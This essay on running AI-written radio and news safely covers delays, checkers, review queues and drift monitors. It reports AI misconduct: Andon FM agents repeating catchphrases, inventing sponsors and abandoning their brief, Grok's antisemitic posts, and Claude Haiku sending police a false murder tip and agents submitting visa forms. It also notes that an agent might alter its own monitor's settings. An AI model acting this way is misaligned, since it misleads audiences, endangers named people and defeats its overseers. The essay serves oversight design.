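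The BBC usually shows these awards two hours late, so it had not chosen the delay with Davidson in mind. During those two hours, the editors also had to cut a three-hour ceremony to fit a two-hour slot, as RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* (2026) reported. The length of a delay is a poor guide to how much of it anyone spends checking for problems. Davidson himself may have trusted the delay too much. He later said that he had expected the BBC to "physically control the sound", according to The Journal's *BBC found to have breached its editorial standards over Bafta racial slur* (2026).

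The edited programme then stayed on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, with the first slur still in it. Reports soon came in, some on social media, but the team on site did not believe the word was audible. At about 9.30 the next morning, the BBC decided to remove the recording, and it took it down at 11.47.

The complaints unit called this slowness a "serious mistake". Nobody could rule out that some viewers would hear the word, and those who already knew what Davidson had shouted were more likely to make it out. The team needed a rule for doubtful cases. If it had taken the recording down while it checked, viewers would have lost access to an awards show for one night.

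Complaints from the public would not have warned the BBC in time. Ofcom received two on the night and 80 the next day, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

### Longer delays for machine-written material

An AI publisher can use much longer delays than a talk show. An agent can write a song introduction at noon, turn it into speech and keep it until the evening, because no caller is waiting for a reply. The main drawback of holding an item is that it may go out of date. An hour makes little difference to a report on a council meeting, whereas a traffic report may be useless after 20 minutes. Some items become false while they are held, such as a report that police are looking for a child who has since come home. Each held item therefore needs an expiry time, after which the agent rewrites it from current sources or drops it.

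The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody acts. On a call-in show, the sound goes out unless someone presses the button. The BBC, by contrast, held Kneecap's performance until it had checked the recording. Releasing by default suits material that is nearly always harmless. Holding by default is better where a single bad item could do serious damage, especially at night, because if the editor is asleep, the worst result is a missed story.

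An AI presenter has to answer live callers immediately, since nobody will stay on the line through a minute of silence after each question. The station can still delay the broadcast, as call-in radio does. It could transmit the conversation 40 seconds later, after software has checked a transcript and cut anything that breaks the rules. The caller still hears everything uncut, so the presenter needs a narrow brief, such as music requests and quiz questions. If the operator wants the presenter to discuss a murder trial with callers, it should record the calls and air them after a person has listened to them, as the BBC did with Kneecap.

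### Sorting a station's output into three tiers

An internet radio station with an AI presenter and one human editor might broadcast day and night, playing 12 songs an hour with an introduction to each and an hourly bulletin of five short news stories. That makes 288 introductions and 120 stories a day. At ten minutes a story, the editor would need 20 hours a day to check the news alone. The operator would therefore sort the output by how much harm a mistake could do.

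| Tier | What goes in it | How it gets on air | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released at once | Song introductions | The station airs them without a hold | A wrong year or album; an invented story about the singer |
| Held for automatic checking | News summaries and listeners' dedications | A checker passes or holds each one within 15 minutes | False statements that the checker passes; sound stories that it holds |
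| Held for a person | Claims about named individuals, elections and emergencies | Nothing airs until the editor approves it | Hurried approvals; good stories that expire in the queue |

Song introductions are in the first tier because they are numerous and a wrong release date hurts nobody. They stay harmless only if they stick to the song, because a model that has to say something lively about a singer may add that the singer once went to prison. The operator can prevent most of this by giving the agent only catalogue facts to work from. Simple software can also compare each introduction with the catalogue and move it up a tier if it contains anything else. Dedications start in the second tier because strangers write them and can put an accusation in a birthday message.

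Ordinary news summaries contain more errors, and more serious ones, than song introductions, but a correction in the next bulletin can usually fix them. The 15-minute delay gives the checker time to compare a story with its sources, and sometimes a second report arrives that contradicts the first. The checker will miss some errors, such as an old article that the agent has mistaken for today's news. It will also hold some good stories, and the operator has to allow time for the editor to deal with them.

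Suppose a fifth of the stories, 24 a day, go straight to the editor. At ten minutes each, they take four hours. If the checker also holds a tenth of the other 96, the editor gets about ten more stories and another hour and 40 minutes' work. All of this fits into an eight-hour shift, but the stories arrive around the clock. If they arrive evenly, only eight of the 24 come in during the shift, and the other 16 have to wait or expire. An operator who cannot accept this needs to hire a second editor or cover less news.

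A person reviews claims about named individuals because someone can lose a job over a false accusation, and many people who heard it will never hear the correction. A person also reviews election stories because a mistake about polling hours can't be fixed once the polls have closed. In an emergency, people act immediately on what they hear, so a false report of a chemical fire could send them onto the roads before anyone corrects it.

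Delay can also do harm in an emergency, since a real flood warning should not wait for an editor who is asleep. The station can make a narrow exception for official warnings, relaying them word for word from a fixed list of authorities without imitating the alert tones. It would still hold anything the agent writes about the emergency in its own words.

The category of named individuals is hard to define. Nearly every story about a town council names somebody, so a rule covering every named person would send most local news to the editor. A narrower rule would cover only claims that would harm the person if they were false. "The mayor opened a library" would then stay in the second tier, and "the mayor took a bribe" would move up. But the software that sorts these claims would sometimes let an accusation through. The operator should probably begin with the broad rule and relax it for the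 kinds of story that the editor always approves, even if the station carries less local news at first.

Sorting must also depend on each item's content. The BBC graded the Glastonbury acts 18 days before the festival weekend, when it could only guess what they would say on stage. A text publisher can read the finished text before publishing it. Both the agent and the checker should be able to move an item up a tier, but only a person should be able to move one down.

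Editors could repeat the BAFTA editors' confusion over two slurs even more easily with machine-written news, because the same false claim may appear in three bulletins, on the website and in a translation. When the editor rejects a story, software should search everything the station has held or released for the same claim and list each copy with its time. The editor can then remove them all, and can check the list when somebody reports an error that the station thinks it has already fixed.

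The station also needs something to play when it discards a bulletin. Eventide's machine has a PANIC button that discards all the stored sound and plays a jingle while the delay builds up again. An AI station can keep a few hours of music and approved introductions for the same purpose. If the checker breaks down overnight, the station plays this material instead of news until someone fixes the checker.

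## Checking output automatically during the delay

On a call-in show, the person at the DUMP button decides what to cut during the delay. An AI publisher can instead use software that reads each item during the delay and either passes it or holds it for a person to review. The comparison with broadcasting works well here because both arrangements check material before it reaches the audience. The software also has the advantage of being able to read every item in full at any hour.

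A checker's recall is the share of rule-breaking items it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items it wrongly holds. Many checkers score each item, and the operator chooses the score at which to hold it. A stricter setting raises both recall and the false-alarm rate.

### Four kinds of checker

The simplest checker compares each item with a list of banned words and holds anything that matches. This takes almost no time and catches nearly every plain swear word, because an AI presenter's script exists as text before any voice reads it. A similar search can find the emergency tones, which are fixed signals. Word lists wrongly hold some innocent text, such as the name of the English town of Scunthorpe, and they miss any offence that uses only ordinary words, such as "The mayor took a bribe."

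A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score new text. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a small one on about 127,000 labelled chatbot conversations. It did as well on public tests as a larger model that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, using about a hundredth of the computing. When Na had the larger model write its reasoning again from scratch, the verdict changed for only about 5% of items, so the verdict was probably fixed before the model wrote its reasons. An editor can use a checker's explanation as a hint about where to look, but it is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

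Classifiers also go out of date when the rules change. *Case as Judge* (2026) tested several systems on social media posts that fell into four levels of risk, then changed the policy that defined the levels. A classifier trained on the old policy caught about 77% of posts at each level on average before the change and 66% after it. The researchers' own system, in which an AI model compares each post with cases that people have already decided, fell only from 84% to 83%. An operator who tightens a rule after a complaint would have to retrain a classifier, but could update the second system by giving it new cases.

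An operator can also give a second AI model the station's written rules along with each item, and change a rule by editing a sentence. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that models which answer without reasoning at length usually take less than a second, and that more detailed rules add only a few hundred milliseconds. Fast models are less accurate, however. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gave fast models the rules of large online communities and tested whether they could identify which rule, if any, a post had broken. One model named the right rule for 44% of the offending posts but wrongly flagged 37% of the acceptable ones. When the software first picked out the rules most likely to apply, false alarms fell to 12%, but the model identified only 29% of the violations. A slower and more capable model would probably do better, and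 a station that holds its news for 15 minutes has time to use one.

The fourth kind of checker compares a story with its sources. It splits the story into separate claims, finds the source passage for each one and asks a model whether the passage supports the claim. This can catch a wrong figure, an invented quotation or a date that is off by a year, but not a mistake in the source itself.

Source checks can produce many false alarms. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a gate that looks for rewrites which turn hearsay into fact, as when "police believe the driver had been drinking" becomes "the driver had been drinking". On a set of 4,800 machine-written sentences, it blocked 37.5% of those that three human annotators had all called clean. Some of these false alarms arose because the gate treats dropping "according to the AP" as a fault, though a news summary may properly do so. It also missed most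 of the details that the models had made up, since it does not look for them. The gate is meant for the notes that AI agents save for later use. It may be more valuable there, because a rumour that enters those notes as a fact can turn up in every later story.

Some checkers search the web in addition to the agent's own sources, and they do best with claims somebody has already investigated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test on claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, in which chatbots did poorly until the researchers supplied good evidence. Most of the claims were older than the test, so it is weak evidence of how chatbots handle breaking news.

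Chatbots appear to have improved at recognising well-known falsehoods. In August 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard found that they gave wrong answers 35% of the time when asked about false claims in the news. A year later, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the claims (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*), although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so the gain is hard to measure. But that same month the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims to its staff both before and after it had published a correction. A false story about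 a small town's treasurer would be even harder for chatbots to recognise, because no fact-checker is likely to have written about it.

### How often AI-written news is wrong

How many errors a checker has to catch depends on how often the agent makes them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was sourcing (31%), such as a link to an article that did not support the claim. A fifth had significant problems with accuracy.

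The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, which make up most of an hourly bulletin. 47% of their answers about the death toll in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of their answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

These figures are from May and June 2025, and the models have improved since. They were already improving then. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since its first study a few months earlier. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

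A newer British test suggests that errors are now less frequent but similar in kind. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current or described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

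Unlike chatbots, which answer questions, an AI publisher writes articles. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 newspaper articles through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged about 9% as partly or wholly machine-written. They then checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one invented or unsupported claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. Detector mistakes are far too rare to explain a gap of that size. All of these articles had passed whatever review the newspapers gave them. Press Gazette keeps a running list of such failures, and Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, includes cases from outlets as large as the New York Times.

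*Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) tested agents that did the whole reporting job. Four agent designs, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, were each given 50 tasks. These ranged from confirming a single fact to investigating conflicts of interest. The agents took between 30 and 60 seconds on average, and their reports scored between 71% and 85% for accuracy. Software scored each report by comparing it with a reference answer, so a report could lose marks for omissions as well as errors.

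An AI's errors are harder to notice than a caller's. A caller who is about to say something outrageous often sounds angry or drunk, so the host can reach for the button early. A language model writes false sentences in the same even prose as true ones. It also rarely reports a failed search or declines a question. No more than 8% of the reports from any of the four designs said plainly that the agent had failed to find something, and the assistants in the EBU study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examines the same overconfidence in models that work from a set of documents, as many AI newsrooms do.

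Checking facts one at a time can also miss output that is misleading as a whole. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got their facts right but lent support to conspiracy theories by leaving out context.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

To illustrate what a checker can and cannot do for a station, suppose the station publishes 500 short items a day, and one in 1,000 breaks a serious rule, such as the ban on slurs. Suppose also that the checker catches 90% of the items that break a serious rule and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't.

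The agent then produces a bad item every other day, or about 183 a year. The checker catches 90% of them, so about 18 a year reach the public. It also holds 1% of the good items, about five a day. Because good items are much more common than bad ones, only about one held item in 12 is bad.

| | One station | 100 stations |
|---|---|---|
| Items a day | 500 | 50,000 |
| Bad items that get through | 18 a year | 5 a day |
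| Good items held | 5 a day | 500 a day |
| Time to read everything, at 30 seconds an item | 4 hours 10 minutes a day | 417 hours a day |
| Time to read only the held items | Under 3 minutes a day | 4 hours 30 minutes a day |

At a single station, one person could read everything in about half a shift, so the checker would mainly provide a second check and cover the hours when nobody is at work. A company with 100 stations would need 52 people on eight-hour shifts to read everything, so it has to rely on the checker. One person can still deal with the held items, but the company airs five bad items every day. If the stations share their bulletins, the company has fewer items to check, but each bad item that gets through reaches every audience at once, as the false emergency tones did in 2023.

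Real checkers may do much worse than this one. Published results can also mislead, because test sets usually contain far more bad items than real output does. *Policy Central* (2026), for example, describes software that looks for contradictions between police policies. On a test set, the software reported 57 conflicts, of which 23 were real. If real conflicts were ten times rarer, it would find about two and still raise the same 34 false alarms. The share of correct reports would fall from 40% to about 6%, even though the software's recall would be the same.

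In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the share of harmful AI answers that checkers caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the figure an operator needs. The test answers covered finance, medicine and law, and some were harmful in ways that only someone who knew the subject would notice. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best checkers caught 64% of the harmful answers. On five public sets of harmful answers, the best average share caught was 32%.

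*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a much better result from a test on the kind of material the system handles. The checker took about 22 milliseconds per item, missed six of 369 violations and wrongly held one of 238 acceptable items. With only 238 acceptable items in the sample, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 2%. The next table applies these measurements to the station with 500 items a day.

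| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Bad items released a year | Good items held a day | Share of held items that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative checker | 90% | 1% | 18 | 5 | 1 in 12 |
| COGNIT-Guard, on its own material | 98% | 0.4% | 3 | 2 | 1 in 5 |
| ExpGuard, on specialist answers | 64% | 1% | 65 | 5 | 1 in 17 |
| ExpGuard, at a stricter setting | 87% | 5% | 24 | 25 | 1 in 59 |
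| Best average on public test sets | 32% | 1% | 124 | 5 | 1 in 32 |

The two ExpGuard rows show why a small operator should accept many false alarms. The stricter setting stops about 40 more bad items a year and adds only ten minutes of reading a day. At 100 stations, the same setting would require 21 hours of reading a day, and the company would have to decide whether the extra protection was worth three salaries.

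### Factual errors are more common

One bad item in 1,000 may be a reasonable guess for slurs, but it is far too low for factual mistakes. Suppose 120 of the station's daily items are news stories, and they contain errors as often as the human-labelled articles that Russell and colleagues checked, where five out of 100 had one. Six stories a day would then contain a mistake. Even a checker that caught 90% of them would let through about 219 a year.

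If one story in five were wrong, the checker would hold about 23 a day, and nearly all of those would contain real errors. An operator with that many errors should improve the agent or give it easier subjects before hiring more editors.

Facts also take longer to review. Thirty seconds is enough to spot a slur, but the editor may need ten minutes to find out whether a story is true. If all the held items in the first example needed ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 54 minutes a day for one station and about 91 hours a day for 100 stations. Sorting items by potential harm before any checker reads them spares the editor much of this work.

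### Two checkers with the same blind spot

An operator might add a second checker to catch the 18 bad items a year that the first one misses. If the second checker also caught 90% of bad items, and its misses were independent of the first's, it would catch about 16 of the 18 and nearly double the number of good items held, to about ten a day. But two AI models often fail on the same items, because their developers trained them on much the same text or built one from the other.

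*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to standard test questions. Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99%. More accurate models tended to have more errors in common, so using two of the best models does not solve the problem of shared errors.

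*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on about 90%. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the effect somewhat because they offer few wrong answers.

For 98% of the questions, however, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. Unlike a vote, a checker doesn't have to produce an answer, so it can hold an item whenever the models disagree and let a person decide. This would catch many more errors than a majority vote, but it would also create a much longer queue, so it probably suits only the riskiest stories.

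The worst arrangement is to have the agent's own model check its work. If the agent wrote a false claim because the model rates it as likely, the checker will tend to pass it for the same reason. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model is more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer when that answer resembles the model's own typical errors. Kraishan and colleagues tested four designs, one of which had a separate editor agent running on the same model as the reporter. That design scored 85% for accuracy, against 71% to 77% for the others, but took about twice as long. With only 50 tasks per design, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Such an editor may help, but the operator should not count it as an independent check.

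Checkers that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same errors. How plausible a sentence sounds has no effect on a word list or on a program that looks up names in a court register. An operator can test any pair of checkers by planting 100 known errors in the stream and counting how many get past both. If the first checker misses 18 bad items a year and the second catches only three of them, the station still airs 15, and the money spent on the second checker would be better spent elsewhere.

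### Why defamation is harder than profanity

A checker can find a swear word from the text alone, because the word is offensive whoever says it. But defamation is, roughly, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the text does not show whether a statement is false. "The treasurer stole £40,000 from the charity" is a fair report if a court has convicted the treasurer. It is libellous if the treasurer was acquitted, or if the thief was another person with the same name.

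A checker that held every accusation would stop most crime reporting and still pass some libels that contain no accusation. For example, "Dr Patel carried out the operation" sounds harmless, but if the patient died, it could ruin a surgeon who was on holiday that day.

Choi and colleagues found a related problem with general moderation services, including one from OpenAI. The services scored less than 1 out of 100 on material like a request for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations", because they are designed to detect abuse, sex and violence. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is about hiding risk from investors. The researchers trained their own checker on specialist material labelled with 13 categories of harm, which include misinformation and privacy but not defamation. An operator therefore cannot assume that a ready-made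 checker covers libel.

Comparing the story with its sources helps more. The checker can confirm that a court report names this treasurer, gives this charge and records a conviction. It should also check whether the story has dropped words such as "alleged" or "prosecutors say", an error that *FACTWASH* tries to detect. But if the agent took the story from a website that had libelled the treasurer, the two texts will match and the checker will pass it. It is generally no defence that someone else published the libel first. For claims that could ruin a person, the station therefore needs a source with first-hand knowledge, such as the court itself, and an editor who reads it.

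### The person who reads the held items

The earlier calculations optimistically assumed that the editor always makes the right decision about a held item. In the first example, 11 of every 12 held items are harmless, so an editor who released everything unread would be right 92% of the time. After some weeks of mostly harmless items, the editor may start to release them after a glance. The FCC's ban on false emergency tones guards against a similar habit in the public, that of ignoring alerts after hearing too many false ones.

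If the editor releases one in five of the bad items that the checker catches, the number reaching the public each year rises from 18 to about 51. Most of those would be items that the software had caught and the editor had released.

An editor can also trust the software too much. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports research by the Open Data Institute, which noted that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system knows better than they do. The research concerned members of the public using chatbots, but an editor could easily make the same mistake. If the checker marks a story as "probably fine, one date unclear", the editor may correct the date and miss an invented quotation in the same story.

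The operator should show the editor each doubtful sentence beside the passage it came from, so that the editor can compare the two instead of judging whether the sentence sounds right. For serious accusations, the editor could write down a decision before seeing the automatic checker's result. A company with 100 stations should also divide its four and a half hours of daily reading among several people.

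To keep screeners alert, airport security inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images they examine, then tells them whether they noticed. A station can also plant a known bad item in the editor's queue each day, as long as the software blocks that item from the air whatever the editor decides. The editor then sees bad items more often, and the operator learns how many the editor misses.

Planted items are also the only practical way for a small station to measure its checker's recall. In the first example, about one in 10,000 items the checker passes is bad. An editor who read 50 of them every day would find a bad one about every 200 days, which is too rare to reveal that recall has fallen from 90% to 60%. If the operator instead sends 100 known bad items through the checker each month, a fall of that size will be obvious in the next test. The planted items should include real mistakes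 the station has made, because errors invented for a test are usually easier to catch.

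## Watching a continuous stream and stopping it

Since 1995, American radio stations have been allowed to broadcast with nobody in the building. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Unattended station operation* lets a licensee do this without prior FCC approval if it uses either "highly stable equipment" or automated monitoring. The rule's wording had not changed as of February 2026. Leaving an AI publisher running overnight is similar, so the FCC's conditions are a good place to start.

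### Conditions for an empty station

The main condition is a way to turn the transmitter off. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transmission system operation* (2010) makes the licensee responsible for keeping the station within the technical rules and requires it to appoint a chief operator. The people who control the transmitter must be able to shut it down at all times. If they work remotely, they need either a continuous remote link or another way to take control and end the transmission within three minutes. A station can also rely on equipment that monitors itself. If that equipment detects a fault that could cause interference and does not alert a person, it must automatically take the station off the air within three hours.

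These limits protect other stations' signals and don't regulate what a presenter says. The rule on unattended stations adds one duty that affects listeners directly, since it requires the licensee to still comply with the Emergency Alert System. The ordinary content rules cover everything else an unattended station broadcasts. Failing to disclose that a plug was paid for is a violation even if nobody was at the station when it aired.

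The analogy with AI publishers is only partly sound. An unattended station usually plays recordings or a network feed that people have chosen beforehand, while an AI station writes new material when nobody is there. A transmitter also has numerical limits for things like power and frequency, so equipment can detect when it goes outside them, but speech has no such limits unless the operator invents some. The FCC allows unattended operation with either highly stable equipment or automated monitoring. An AI publisher can use only the monitoring, because a language model running unsupervised for months is not highly stable, and an experiment with four radio stations shows how unstable it can be.

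### Six months of Andon FM

In December 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, launched four internet radio stations, one each run by Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Each agent got $20 and the same short prompt, which included the line "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit." The agents could buy songs, plan the schedule, search the web for news, reply to people on X, take listeners' calls and manage the station's money, according to Shimabukuro (2026). The instructions also led them to treat the broadcast as endless.

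Andon Labs published its results in May 2026. The Gemini station had developed a catchphrase and came to use it up to 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. For 84 days, about 99% of its commentary followed one template. The Grok station repeated one line about the weather roughly every three minutes, also for 84 days, or about 40,000 times in total. It also announced sponsors that did not exist.

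The Claude station, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, turned to activism after it came across one news story. Barrett Media (2026) reported that the station spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air. The GPT station, OpenAIR, was uneventful throughout.

Together, the stations earned only a few hundred dollars in about six months. Gemini's station, the one with the catchphrase, made the only real sponsorship deal, worth $45, so income isn't a reliable sign to an operator that the output is fine.

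We can conclude less about the four models than the results suggest, because each model ran one station once. A second Gemini station might never have settled on a catchphrase. Andon Labs also changed models during the run, so a station's behaviour in different months may come from different models. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may perform better over long periods. The 84 days also don't show how long a careful operator would take to notice a problem, since the experiment was designed to see what the agents would do if left alone. The experiment does establish that a station can go badly wrong for months without broadcasting anything illegal. In August 2026 Shimabukuro, who wrote his article with ChatGPT's help, called Andon FM the clearest public demonstration so far of broadcasting by agents that plan and act for themselves.

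### Good items, bad station

This kind of gradual change is called drift. It is often visible only across many items, so a checker that reads each one separately will tend to miss it.

| Station | What went wrong | What a checker would make of one item | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | One catchphrase and one template, over and over | Harmless, so it passes | Counting phrases and templates |
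| Grok | The same weather line every three minutes | Passes for as long as it matches the forecast | Counting exact repeats |
| Grok | Invented sponsors | Held, if the checker has a list of signed contracts | The item itself |
| Claude | A music station became an activist one | Mostly lawful opinion, so it passes | Measuring the share of each topic |
| GPT | Nothing much | Passes | Nothing to find |

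Only the invented sponsors were clearly wrong when judged individually. A checker that compared the weather line with the current forecast would have flagged it once the weather changed, but an ordinary classifier would have passed it 40,000 times.

Drift probably occurs because the agent's earlier output feeds into each new item, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input. A phrase that appears twice in the agent's notes becomes a little more likely to appear a third time. Human presenters have habits too, but they get bored, and a colleague or listener usually tells them to stop.

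The easiest way to detect drift is to have someone listen. When 99% of the commentary follows one template, a person who picks ten breaks at random has a 90% chance of hearing the same template ten times. Ten short breaks take perhaps five minutes, so a daily sample would have exposed the Gemini station's problem on almost any of those 84 days. Sampling works less well while a change is still small. If the template filled only a tenth of the commentary, a typical sample would contain one example, which would not seem unusual. A program that counts everything can detect the change at that stage.

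### A monitor for drift

The station described earlier has 288 song introductions and 120 news stories a day. A simple program can keep running totals of what the station's scripts contain without using an AI model.

The program could start by recording every run of four or more words and alerting the editor when any of them has appeared more than 24 times in the past 24 hours. The editor would exempt the station's name and a few stock lines such as "you're listening to". How soon this rule would have caught a catchphrase like Gemini's depends on how quickly the phrase spread.

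| How the phrase reaches 229 uses a day | When the rule fires | Head start on the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from zero over 30 days | Day 4 | 26 days |
| Starts at one a day and doubles every four days | Day 19 | 12 days |
| Jumps straight to 229 | After two and a half hours | None |

In the doubling case, listeners would have heard the phrase about 160 times by the time the rule fired and about 1,350 times by the peak. A lower threshold would fire sooner, but it would also fire on phrases that are repeated legitimately in the news. On the day of a flood, every bulletin may properly include the phrase "the river is expected to peak". A phrase alarm should therefore prompt a person to check the broadcast, but should not stop the station by itself.

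Detecting templates takes one extra step, because the words change with each song. The program replaces names, titles, numbers and times with blanks, then counts how many introductions have become identical. If one pattern accounts for more than a quarter of a day's commentary, the program alerts the editor. A cruder test is to compress the day's scripts with ordinary compression software. Repetitive text shrinks much further than varied text, so a compressed file half the usual size is worth checking, even if the program has found no pattern.

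Exact repeats are the easiest to catch. Suppose the rule allows the same sentence four times an hour. At one repeat every three minutes, the fifth use of Grok's weather line would have triggered an alert to the editor 12 minutes after the first.

To track topics, the station needs a model to label each break as, say, music, listeners' messages, local news or politics. If politics normally makes up 5% of the 288 introductions, chance alone will rarely move that share by more than three percentage points in a day. An alarm set at 10%, or about 29 political introductions, would therefore stay silent on most days. The model will mislabel some breaks, but this matters less than it does for a checker, because the program only compares today's total with earlier totals that contain the same sort of mistakes.

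A program that compares each week only with the one before will miss slow change. If the agent mentions a politician 10% more often each week, an alarm set at a 50% weekly rise never fires, yet after six months the agent mentions the politician 12 times as often. The program should also compare each week with a fixed period that someone has listened to and approved. When the station changes its output on purpose, for example by adding an election programme, the editor approves a new period.

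The program should also measure silence. A few seconds of dead air can mean a broken connection, and several hours of music without speech can mean that the agent has stopped writing introductions. On a text site, the program can time the gap since the last article. An agent that announces it is quitting, as Claude's did, may well go quiet afterwards. The station can fill the gap automatically, but a person should find out why it happened.

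It also helps to track how many items the checker from the previous stage holds. At the illustrative station with 500 items a day, it holds about five or six a day. Three in one hour would happen by chance only about once a month, so that is a good reason to wake somebody up. The usual causes would be a change in the agent, a change in the checker, or a stranger feeding the station abusive messages, all of which need attention.

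The agent must have no control over any of this. If it can edit the monitor's settings or list of exempt phrases, it may change them while trying to get an item published. The monitor can also break, so the station can have it send a signal every few minutes and switch to backup music when the signals stop. Trains have long used the same idea, with a handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go.

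### Grok on X, July 2025

When a failure is sudden and obvious, how fast someone notices and acts matters most. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X, and no person approves its replies. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length.

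According to xAI, the trouble began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update accidentally restored some old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI found that this second instruction reinforced whatever leanings were already in the thread, so a hateful post pushed Grok towards more hate. The same feedback loop causes drift, but here it ran over a few replies instead of a few weeks.

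Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and started to investigate. The company turned Grok's replies off at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update and more than three hours after staff noticed the problem. During the investigation, staff tried removing different instructions to find out which ones were responsible. That was sensible, but they could have done it with Grok switched off.

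X users seem to have done much of the monitoring of Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI, in its first statement, thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find problems quickly. xAI also said that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that any earlier check was weak. A small radio station broadcasting at night cannot count on millions of people to report problems.

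The update went live late in the evening, just before the hours that were hardest to monitor. An operator can avoid this by making changes only at the start of a shift and having someone read the output for the first hour. It can also use a program to compare the full instructions that reach the model with the approved text every time, and hold all output if any line differs. Such a program would have found the restored instructions before Grok wrote its first reply, and no one would have had to judge whether a post was offensive.

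### A false tip to the police

Anthropic took far longer to notice a mistake by its own model. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented example tasks for random web pages and carried them out. On a police page with a tip form, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) noted.

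The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, while reviewing old transcripts. The review had begun in July with cybersecurity tests and left the tests Anthropic considered less risky until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic ended the test process on the day it found the tip but did not tell the police until 7 October. By then the police had had the tip for 81 days without knowing it, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

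Anthropic stopped quickly once it knew, but it was slow to find out and then slow to tell the people affected. It says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but the police did not need a finished review to search their records for one tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". Novaknown objects that a police spam filter kept the impact small, and that nothing on Anthropic's side caught the tip. Both are right, but an operator should pay more attention to Novaknown's point, because a failure that was harmless only by luck is as much a reason to fix the system as one that did harm.

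No drift monitor would have found this tip, since it was a single form among many tasks, so the operator also needs a rule about which actions the agent may take. According to ABC News, Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and "destructive" submissions, but did not ban submitting ordinary forms. A list of forbidden actions will nearly always leave something out. It is safer to list what the agent may do, such as publishing to the station's own site and reading other sites, and to block everything else until a person allows it. An AI publisher's news-gathering agent will constantly come across tip lines, comment boxes and contact forms, so it needs this kind of limit.

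A more serious case of noticing a problem late occurred in the same report period. Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, according to press accounts that Novaknown collected. The government processed none of them. If someone at Anthropic had looked into the first application, the agents might not have sent the other 19.

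### Cutting the connection

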